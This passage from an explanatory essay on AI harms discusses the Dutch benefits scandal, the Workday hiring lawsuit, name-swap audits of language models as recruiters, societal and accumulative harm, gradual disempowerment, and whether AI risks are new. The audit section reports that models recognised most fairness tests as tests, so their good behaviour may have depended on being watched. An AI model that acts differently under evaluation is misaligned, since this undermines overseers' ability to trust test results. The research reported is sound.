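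The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed every application from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely on average to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

Even if the tax authority had found more mistakes in some groups, the reason might have been that it checked those groups more. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, 10% of each group's applications contain a mistake, and officials check 200 from the first group and 100 from the second. They will find about 20 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained on those totals would rate the first group as twice as risky. The Council of Europe warns of such self-fulfilling prophecies, and adds that an action can be discriminatory purely because of its effect on a protected group, even if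 the evidence behind it is sound.

The Dutch data protection authority held, without relying on error rates, that a second nationality should have played no part in these decisions. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and officials who had withheld information, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair. In May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop large-scale data profiling for detecting fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

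### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over AI in hiring is much less settled. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in February 2023. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI tools disproportionately screen out Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this, and says that its tools assess only qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

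In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had alleged no facts that suggested intent. She allowed the claim of disparate impact to proceed. Such a claim requires a significant disparity between groups, a specific practice, and evidence that the practice caused the disparity.

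Lin also held that a software company can be liable as an employer's legal "agent" if the employer has delegated part of its job to the company. A spreadsheet vendor isn't an agent if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet doesn't take part in the choice. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin imagined a vendor selling employers a tool that secretly excludes graduates of historically Black colleges. If the vendor weren't liable, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination, since the employers wouldn't know about it.

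In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 sue Workday together (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), she ruled that federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact. In June she let claims under California law proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, but dismissed one on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it improperly.

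Mobley's own record can't establish harm to a group. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). If each application had that chance independently, roughly 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But one person's applications aren't independent, because the same weakness may lead every employer to reject them. With so many applicants, some will also have long runs of rejections under any system.

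The plaintiffs asked in September to sue as a class. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

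That comparison would be powerful if it covered rejection rates for older and younger applicants, but a list of similar rejections doesn't measure a disparity. Those rates are hard to obtain because the data the plaintiffs received don't include age. Not recording ages may make it harder for a company to discriminate deliberately, but it also makes it harder for anyone to find out whether older applicants do worse. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

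### Auditing language models as recruiters

Researchers can test language models by sending them pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as hiring managers and decide whether each candidate should get a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real job adverts and gave each model 24,024 pairs of CVs, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name.

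The audit's only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, a larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found at large American employers. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. With only one model from 2023, the audit is weak evidence of a general change since then, but it shows that the direction of bias depends on the model.

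The results for GPT-3.5-turbo also illustrate why individual members of a group may find it hard to see harm to the group. In about 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer. In 953 pairs only the candidate with the white name got an interview, and in 443 only the candidate with the Black name did. An employer's biased system could therefore have screened a Black applicant many times without the bias affecting them, and they might even have gained from it once.

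More realistic prompts can reveal larger gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details to hiring prompts, such as a company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, even though simple instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in plainer tests. They reduced the gaps by finding and neutralising the patterns inside a model that correspond to race and gender.

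The choice of outcome to test also matters, because a model could shortlist more women than men and still suggest paying the women less. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five mostly older models estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had also described the men in terms like "technical lead" and the women in terms like "people manager". When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of the eight tests. The models' written recommendations also used more words about warmth and fewer about agency for women, largely echoing the descriptions in the CVs.

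The latest evidence is more reassuring. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, ranked, or accepted or rejected applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. The results were precise enough to suggest that a large ranking penalty is unlikely in hiring, but too imprecise to suggest the same for lending or triage.

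The models could have behaved well because they recognized the test. When shown four identical applications under names suggesting different races, they always ranked them equal, and when asked afterwards, they described 89% of such requests as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised comparisons among applicants of varying quality. Without being asked, the models described these comparisons as tests only 2% of the time.

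In those disguised rankings, candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest gap between racial groups, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. An employer who submits candidates in alphabetical order could therefore slightly disadvantage people with surnames late in the alphabet, who would have no reason to suspect it.

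## Harm to society

AI can damage things that everyone in a country relies on, including people who never deal with an AI system. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. She defines collective harm as the sum of similar harms to the members of a group. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large that goes "over and above the sum of individual interests".

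Smuha gives three examples of harm to society. The first is biased face recognition, which harms each person it wrongly singles out and people of colour collectively. It also harms society, because people of every skin colour have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. The second is voter manipulation, which damages democracy. The third is officials' reliance on models they can't assess. If nobody can properly answer for the legality of an official decision, the rule of law is weakened even for people who never receive such a decision.

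### Why individual complaints miss it

European law mostly leaves it to individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI. Smuha gives three reasons why they often won't. They may not know that a system has affected them (the knowledge gap problem), or their own loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have agreed to the practice because they gain from it (the egocentrism problem). For example, someone might let a free app use their data, and a political campaign might then use the data to manipulate somebody else.

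Societal harm also tends to appear late, after many organisations have done the same thing many times, so it is hard to show who caused it. Smuha points out that pollution has the same features and that European environmental law applies before there is a victim. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on a project before the authority approves it, and challenge a decision that ignored these rights.

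Smuha wants similar rules for AI. Developers and public bodies would publish assessments of a system's likely effects on society, a public agency would monitor the actual effects, and anyone could challenge a public body's unlawful use of AI without proving personal harm. She admits that harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, argues that the EU's rules deal with technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, but still not with the cumulative effects of lawful AI.

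### Whether societal harm is more than a sum

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and one candidate would win by 50,000 votes. A covert campaign can reverse the result by switching just over 25,000 votes, or about one in 400. The voters it manipulates may be happy with how they voted. Most of the harm falls on the millions of people the campaign never reached, who get a government that the electorate would not otherwise have chosen.

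This supports Smuha's claim that the harm reaches people who have no contact with the system. But the harm could still be just the sum of 10 million individual losses, because each voter has a personal interest in a fair election. Each person likewise benefits from fair courts, even without ever entering one, partly because fair courts make other people more likely to keep their promises.

Equality is a better example of something whose loss may not reduce to a sum of harms to individuals. A faulty model might wrongly refuse a benefit to 1,000 people in each of two countries, all of whom lose the same amount. In one country the 1,000 are a random mix, and in the other they all belong to one ethnic minority. Many people would say the second case is worse. Someone who counts only harm to persons could point to the fear and humiliation that other members of the minority feel, but that doesn't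 explain the difference if nobody discovers the pattern. People who still think the second case is worse may believe that equality matters in itself. The usual reply is Parfit's levelling-down objection. If equality matters in itself, refusing the benefit to everyone would make things better in one respect, even though nobody would gain.

Smuha's practical argument holds even if societal harm is only the sum of 10 million small losses, because no single person has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

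### Losses too small to notice

In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, the computer ethicist Walter Maner (1996) imagines a programmer who moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts into his own. He makes $6,000 a year, while each customer loses six cents. The theft is profitable because moving half a cent by computer costs far less than half a cent, and the program runs unattended. Maner offers the case as evidence that computers raise new ethical issues. It also shows how someone can wrong a large number of people without taking an amount that any of them would miss.

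Parfit's "harmless torturers", from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), are a more disturbing version. A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of every one of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but after a thousand presses all the victims are in agony.

The small effects in Parfit's case add up within each victim, but in Maner's they add up only in the thief's account. Each bank customer loses six cents a year, however many other customers there are. The bank would resemble the torture chamber if a thousand programmers ran the same scheme, because each customer would then lose $60 a year.

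AI could easily cause this kind of harm because writing and sending messages with it takes so little effort. If a thousand companies each send everyone in a country one extra message a week, and each message takes two seconds to delete, everyone loses about 33 minutes a week, though each company accounts for only two seconds of that.

The counterfactual account of harm seems to imply that no torturer harms anyone, because a victim would feel just as bad after 999 presses as after 1,000. But if each press made no difference, a thousand of them would make no difference either. At least some presses must therefore make a victim worse off, even if the victim can't tell which. Parfit also thought that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A regulator could apply this idea by limiting the total number of messages, as it might limit total pollution, rather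 than looking for one company whose messages do noticeable damage.

### Shared goods that decay

Trust in evidence can decline even if most people never fall for a fake. Suppose 100 videos of officials taking bribes are in circulation and only one is fake. A viewer who believes one has a 99% chance of being right. If cheap AI tools add another 98 fakes, the chance falls to 50%, and the real videos no longer prove much. A corrupt official can then dismiss a real recording as AI-generated, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Some of the fakes may have started as labelled satire and lost their labels as people shared them.

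AI can lead a profession to stop training newcomers, even without any deception. Suppose a law firm spends $100,000 training a new lawyer. The trainee does routine work worth $50,000, and the firm can expect another $60,000 from the lawyer's skill later, so it gains $10,000 overall. The skill is worth more than $60,000, but many trainees take it to other firms. If AI does the routine work for almost nothing, the firm loses about $40,000 on each trainee and has good reason to stop hiring them. If every firm does this, the profession will eventually run short of experienced lawyers, including those who can check the AI's work.

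The firms haven't wronged anyone, because they don't owe any graduate a job. This is a problem for Smuha, who follows Feinberg in counting only wrongful setbacks as harm. She could say that lawmakers wronged people by foreseeing the shortage and doing nothing, but it seems simpler to say that people are harmed if they are worse off because they can no longer find a competent lawyer. Clients might lose little, though, if AI becomes good enough to do the senior lawyers' work too, without anyone needing to check it.

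### Influence campaigns in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two covert political campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) describes both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

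Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 of these articles. The operators' AI-written comments on social media attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rated the campaigns 5 and 4 out of 6 for severity. They were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported that it considered high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). They are good evidence that covert operators who use AI can get false stories into real publications.

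The campaigns are much weaker evidence that AI was decisive. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. The centre's unwitting employees seem to have written much of its research themselves. OpenAI thought the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". But it can't see what operators do with other companies' models, so it may have underestimated AI's role.

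We also don't know whether the campaigns changed anyone's opinion. Some of the information about their success comes from the operators' reports to their bosses, and the operators have a reason to exaggerate. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle it, because they measured persuasion in conversations with chatbots, and most readers of a planted article never discuss it with one.

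### Newcomers to mathematics

Mathematics is an early test of what happens to a profession when AI can do much of its work. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected academic posts to become harder to get.

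Many respondents to an MIT mathematics department survey seem to use AI mainly to keep up with each other. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. If everyone pays to avoid falling behind, they could all end up poorer without anyone gaining an advantage.

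The survey's respondents weren't a random sample, which is a serious weakness. DeepTech explains that the three researchers, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned a small survey of their own department, which then spread to nearly 60 institutions. Worried people may have been more likely to pass it on and to answer it. Respondents who said they were less likely to stay also hadn't necessarily decided to leave. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, calls the results "what a dying field looks like", but showing that would take several years of figures on how many people enter and leave the field.

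Mathematicians disagree about how much would be lost if many did leave. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to DeepTech, the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked but people have not yet understood. Someone who cares only about establishing what is true can see this as pure gain. But Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, regards mathematics as a human practice, which can't survive unless people have the opportunity to study it.

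Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more hopeful in *Mathematics of the Future*. They expect mathematicians to spend more time interpreting and explaining AI's results, and want universities to consider talks, discussion and oral examinations as well as papers when hiring. This could preserve the training of newcomers, but only if someone pays for it once research papers no longer depend on junior mathematicians.

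### Jobs and systemic risk

The governments at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a regular review of the science. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, also titled *International AI safety report 2026*, the report covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and makes no specific policy recommendations. The systemic risks include effects on the labour market and human autonomy.

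This classification sorts harms by how they come about, whereas Smuha's sorts them by whose interests suffer. For instance, a covert campaign to swing an election is malicious use, but the harm is societal. A translator's lost income is part of a systemic risk, but it is also a harm to an individual.

AI's effects on jobs have been mixed so far. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, early evidence suggests less demand for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, and more demand for skills that complement it, such as machine learning programming. Newer research found no significant effect on overall employment. However, The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard* quotes the report as finding "signs of declining demand for early-career workers" in some occupations.

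Both findings can be true. Suppose an occupation accounts for 2% of a country's jobs and a tenth of its workers are juniors. If the occupation loses a fifth of its junior jobs, total employment falls by only 0.04%, which would hardly show in national statistics. AI might not be the cause of a fall in junior hiring, since employers also tend to cut it when interest rates rise or business is slow. The report also dates from February 2026, and models have become much more capable since then. According to Computer Weekly, some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect large falls in employment and wages.

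The report's concern about autonomy is partly that people who rely on AI may lose skills and accept its mistakes too readily. A study of Polish doctors by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) gives some support to this. Before the doctors had AI for colonoscopies, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. After they had become used to AI, the rate among patients they examined without it was 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

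### How harm could accumulate into catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" path to AI catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until some event triggers a collapse from which humanity can't recover. Other accounts often involve one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. If Kasirzadeh is right, people who work to reduce manipulation, surveillance or unemployment are also working to prevent catastrophe.

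Kasirzadeh illustrates how AI could harm society with a scenario set in 2040. In it, AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust any source of information, so they can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

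She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic. The scenario also relies on a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A trigger that a healthy society could easily survive would better illustrate the accumulative path.

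Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic. She proposes a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. But she leaves open how to set the thresholds at which accumulated harm becomes critical. Without them, a monitor could record rising unemployment and falling trust for years and not know whether collapse was any closer.

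Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which nothing collapses. The economy may even boom, but people lose control of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work.
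2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, organisations that keep relying on people lose out to those that don't.
3. People then lose much of their influence. A strike has no force if AI can replace the strikers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence laws and culture.
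5. Eventually people can't meaningfully influence what happens to them, and can't reverse the change.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but no longer direct the economy, and absolute disempowerment when people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is milder, and it counts as harm only if controlling one's own future is part of a good life, since people might be better off in other respects than they are now.

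Oil-rich states are a partial test of the third step. Many governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes are undemocratic, which fits the argument. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one despite its large oil revenue. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government loses one reason to listen to its citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, and on this argument AI would remove that need as well.

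### Whether people would stop it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues from a sociological perspective that both theories treat people as onlookers. In Jedlička's view, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes each problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new laws. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12, and the Hollywood writers who won rules on AI in 2023. Many workers now at risk are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so disempowerment might not happen everywhere at once.

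Kulveit and colleagues did anticipate resistance, but they argue that people who resist will lose out to competitors who don't, and that AI could make it harder for people to coordinate. Jedlička's own historical examples are mixed, since the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. The disagreement is mostly about timing, because resistance is likely to work only if people organise while employers and governments still need them.

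American voters showed on 3 November 2026 that they can obstruct AI's expansion, siding against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

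Foreign manipulation probably doesn't explain these results. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign, probably from China, against data centres. The campaign exploited concerns that Americans already had, and OpenAI found no evidence that it spread widely.

A ballot measure avoids the problem that Smuha identified with lawsuits, because voters don't have to prove that a data centre has harmed them personally. But the results don't show that data centres caused the harms voters feared. Nor do they show that most Americans oppose data centres, since such measures tend to appear where opponents are already organised. A company that loses a vote can build in another town. And these votes took place in an economy that still depends on human work, so we can't infer from them whether voters would have the same power in one that didn't.

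## When a risk counts as new

Most of the harms described so far have older versions. Police arrested people on mistaken identifications before face recognition existed, and governments planted false stories in foreign newspapers. To mitigate risks that earlier technologies did not pose, people first need a way to identify them.

A risk can be new in at least four senses:

- It is new in kind if nothing relevantly like it could happen before. Until people built nuclear reactors, no industrial accident could make a town radioactive.
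- It is new in degree if an old danger becomes likelier, faster, cheaper or more severe. Con artists have long imitated relatives on the phone, but voice-cloning software can ring thousands of families in an afternoon.
- It is new in combination if the ingredients are old but nobody could put them together. Cameras, face search and public address lists are each familiar, but together they let a stalker find out where a stranger on the street lives.
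- It is merely newly noticed if it was there all along. A firm that audits its recruitment model may discover a bias that its recruiters always had, because nobody ever sent the recruiters thousands of matching CVs.

A difference of degree can justify a new rule. American police may follow a suspect down the street without a warrant. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that they generally need one to obtain a week of someone's phone location records. With such records, police can trace every phone owner's movements, including those from past weeks, which they couldn't do by following people.

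### Policy vacuums and the odometer test

Philosophers had much of this argument about computers before they had it about AI. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argued that computers keep creating policy vacuums, or gaps in the rules, because they are "logically malleable", meaning that they can do anything people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps.

A policy vacuum often comes with what Moor called a conceptual muddle. For example, a supervisor should perhaps be allowed to read a subordinate's email if email is like a letter on company stationery, but probably not if it is like a private phone call. Somebody has to work out what kind of thing email is before choosing a rule. Moor saw no vacuum in the case of stealing a computer, which is much like stealing a car. He accepted that other fields have vacuums too, such as medicine when doctors first had to decide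 how to treat brain-dead patients, but he claimed that computing produces far more of them.

Maner, whose bank thief appeared earlier, made a stronger claim, that some ethical problems are unique to computing. Such a problem has to meet three conditions:

1. Computer technology is centrally and essentially involved.
2. The problem exploits some unique property of that technology.
3. The problem would not have arisen without it, or at least not in its present, highly altered form.

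Maner checks whether the computer is essential by looking for a satisfactory analogy that involves some other machine. The analogy is satisfactory only if people can easily transfer their moral intuitions from it.

His first example is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that counted the days since 1 January 1900 and stored the total in a space that could hold no number above 32,767. On the morning of 19 September 1989, the count reached 32,768, the whole system collapsed, and staff had to work by hand for a long time. A car's mechanical odometer also runs out of digits and returns to zero, but Maner rejects the comparison because the car keeps going. The comparison would work only if the engine, brakes and wheels all stopped when the odometer rolled over.

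The blackout of November 1965 is a better analogy than the odometer. A single protective relay tripped at a power station in Ontario, and the failure spread until about 30 million people in Canada and the United States had no electricity. The relay was a small, non-computing part of a tightly connected system. Our intuitions about it transfer well, including that engineers should test such parts and that hospitals should have a backup. Failing to think of an analogy may show only that nobody has looked hard enough.

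Maner's example of software copying is more persuasive. Copying a program differs from shoplifting because the owner still has a usable original. But someone who sneaks into a half-empty cinema also deprives the owner only of the price of a ticket.

Maner thinks that people have to discover new values and principles where no good analogy exists, but that doesn't follow from the hospital case. The hospital needed better-tested software, and the value at stake, keeping patients safe, has long been part of medicine.

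### New species of old problems

In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2001) regards the ethical problems raised by computers as new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve familiar ideas such as privacy, harm or responsibility, but with a new feature that makes the old rules hard to apply. She argues mainly that people could not otherwise recognise them as moral problems. If creatures arrived from space and behaved oddly, we would have no grounds for calling their behaviour immoral unless it resembled something like killing or lying.

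Johnson doesn't think applying old rules is mechanical. When people first wanted to own software, lawmakers could have treated a program as the expression of an idea, which copyright protects. They could also have treated it as a process for changing the inside of a machine, which a patent might protect, or as a series of mental steps, which nobody should own. She argues that no answer was correct in advance, and that lawmakers partly made software what it is by choosing. Copying the old rules can also waste a chance to improve them.

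Moor objects that Johnson makes the old categories sound too fixed. He writes, "The novelty of the species sometimes infects the genus!" Early in the twentieth century, American authorities refused copyright for piano rolls, the punched paper that operates a player piano, because people couldn't read them. Copyright later grew to cover programs that only machines can read, which changed what copyright meant.

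Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, distinguish five positions in this dispute.

| Position | Main claim | Weakness, according to Floridi and Sanders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No resolution | Computer ethics has no foundation, and its dilemmas have no solution | People have since solved many of them with laws and professional codes |
| Professional | Computer ethics is the ethics of a profession, like that of engineers | Privacy and access to technology concern everyone, not just professionals |
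| Radical (Maner) | Some problems are absolutely unique and need a completely new approach | None of Maner's cases is uncontroversially unique |
| Conservative (Johnson) | The problems are new species of old ones, so existing theories are enough | It is unclear which theory to apply, or how different a species must be before the old theories fail |
| Innovative (their own) | The problems are not unique, but are new enough to call for a new general theory | The theory is not immediately useful for solving specific problems |

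Floridi and Sanders's own theory, information ethics, gives every "information object" some minimal claim to respect and counts damage to the world of information as bad in itself. Deriving a rule about reading employees' email from these principles would take many more steps. Their criticism of Maner is more useful for preventing harm. They argue that even if a topic is unique, the discipline that studies it need not be. For example, abortion is a specifically medical problem, but ethicists can discuss it by adapting general moral theories.

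### Floridi's three unprecedented problems

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) sorts the problems of AI into exacerbated, renewed and unprecedented ones. Bias, privacy, accountability, job losses and cyberattacks are old problems that AI worsens or reshapes. He classes copyright, "hypersuasion" and the future of content as unprecedented, though all three have fairly close precedents.

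The copyright problem is partly about who, if anyone, is the author of a work made with AI. American courts faced a similar question in 1884, when a printing company argued that a photograph of Oscar Wilde had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed, since the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. We can likewise ask how much the user of an image generator chose, though it will often be little. It is harder to find a precedent for training AI on books. Writers have always learned from other writers, but none could read millions of books and then compete with all their authors at once.

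Hypersuasion is Floridi's word for AI's power to steer people's beliefs and choices. A door-to-door canvasser can adapt to each listener but reaches few people, while a broadcaster reaches millions with one message. AI can adapt to each listener and reach millions, and that combination makes the risk new. It is still unclear how dangerous the combination is, since tailoring messages to personal data added little in the persuasion experiments described earlier.

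Writing about the future of content, Floridi says it matters profoundly whether Anne Frank or ChatGPT wrote a page of a diary, even if nobody can tell from the page. But readers knew before AI that a document's origin can matter more than its style. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* published diaries supposedly by Adolf Hitler that turned out to be forged. AI has mainly made such forgeries much cheaper to produce.

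None of the three is clearly new in kind. Calling them "unprecedented" is fairer if it means that existing rules handle them poorly, which is largely how Floridi describes copyright. *Ethics and AI Issues* similarly finds that Richard Mason's 1986 categories of computer ethics still fit, apart from a new set of societal issues. Within the old categories, AI has turned some possibilities into realities.

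### Who has to prove that a risk is new

Regulators have to act before philosophers agree on whether AI's risks are new, so they need a default assumption. Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci proposed one to NIST when it was planning its AI risk framework. Their *Response to “Request for Information”* (2021) recommended a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend the risks of other digital technology unless somebody proves otherwise.

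Under this proposal, an organisation that finds a gap first tries to repair the existing rules, for AI and other software alike. It writes new standards only if repair proves unworkable, and it makes them fit with the old ones. Grotto and colleagues point out that a new technology doesn't necessarily bring new risks, and that AI will run alongside or inside ordinary software for the foreseeable future. A bank with one set of rules for its AI and another for the database the AI reads from could easily duplicate work and leave a gap between the two.

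The opposite mistake is to treat a new risk as an old one and rely on a safeguard that no longer works. Software companies usually list security flaws and issue patches for them. Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) explains that a weakness in machine learning can instead be inherent in how the model learned its task. A company could follow its patching policy perfectly and remain exposed. Duplicated paperwork usually does less harm than an unguarded danger, so it seems sensible to demand less proof that a risk is new when the possible harm is severe.

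NIST did publish a separate framework for AI, but the argument has returned with each new kind of system. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, argued in comments to NIST that generative AI doesn't present a standalone set of risks that demands separate frameworks. NIST later asked whether its existing frameworks needed extensions for AI agents. It received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Asking about extensions rather than a replacement is close to what Grotto and colleagues wanted.

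### The danger of calling AI new ground

Mistakenly believing that a risk is new can itself cause harm. Mussgnug (2025) argues in *Technology as uncharted territory* that treating AI as new moral ground encourages developers to ignore norms that already apply. Therapists, for example, have strict duties of confidentiality, but some companies offer chatbots as a comparable service and share users' intimate conversations for purposes such as targeted marketing. If these chatbots are a new part of mental health care, their developers already owe users confidentiality. Treating AI as a separate realm with its own ethics makes that duty optional.

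Mussgnug's other main example is the use of satellite images and phone records to estimate poverty. Experts who measure poverty have learned to justify their choice of measure, test it and state its limits. Machine learning developers commonly skip these steps, so aid may go to the wrong places. Mussgnug blames ethicists as well as developers, because ethicists can advise on AI in both medicine and finance if they don't need to know about either field.

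One objection is that existing norms can be bad, and AI may be a good opportunity to change them. Mussgnug accepts this and asks only that developers justify departing from a norm. Another difficulty is that a general-purpose chatbot has no single setting, since it might help with homework, a tax return or a panic attack. Mussgnug replies that its developers must respect the norms of all these settings, much as a person behaves differently at work and in church, and admits that this is "a tall order".

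Both examples show developers disregarding norms, but they don't show that developers did so because they thought AI raised new moral questions. A company that can sell its users' data has a simpler motive. The norms may also lack legal force. According to Mussgnug, American health privacy rules are not enforced for mental health AI. The law has a gap here, even though there is little doubt about how a confidant should behave.

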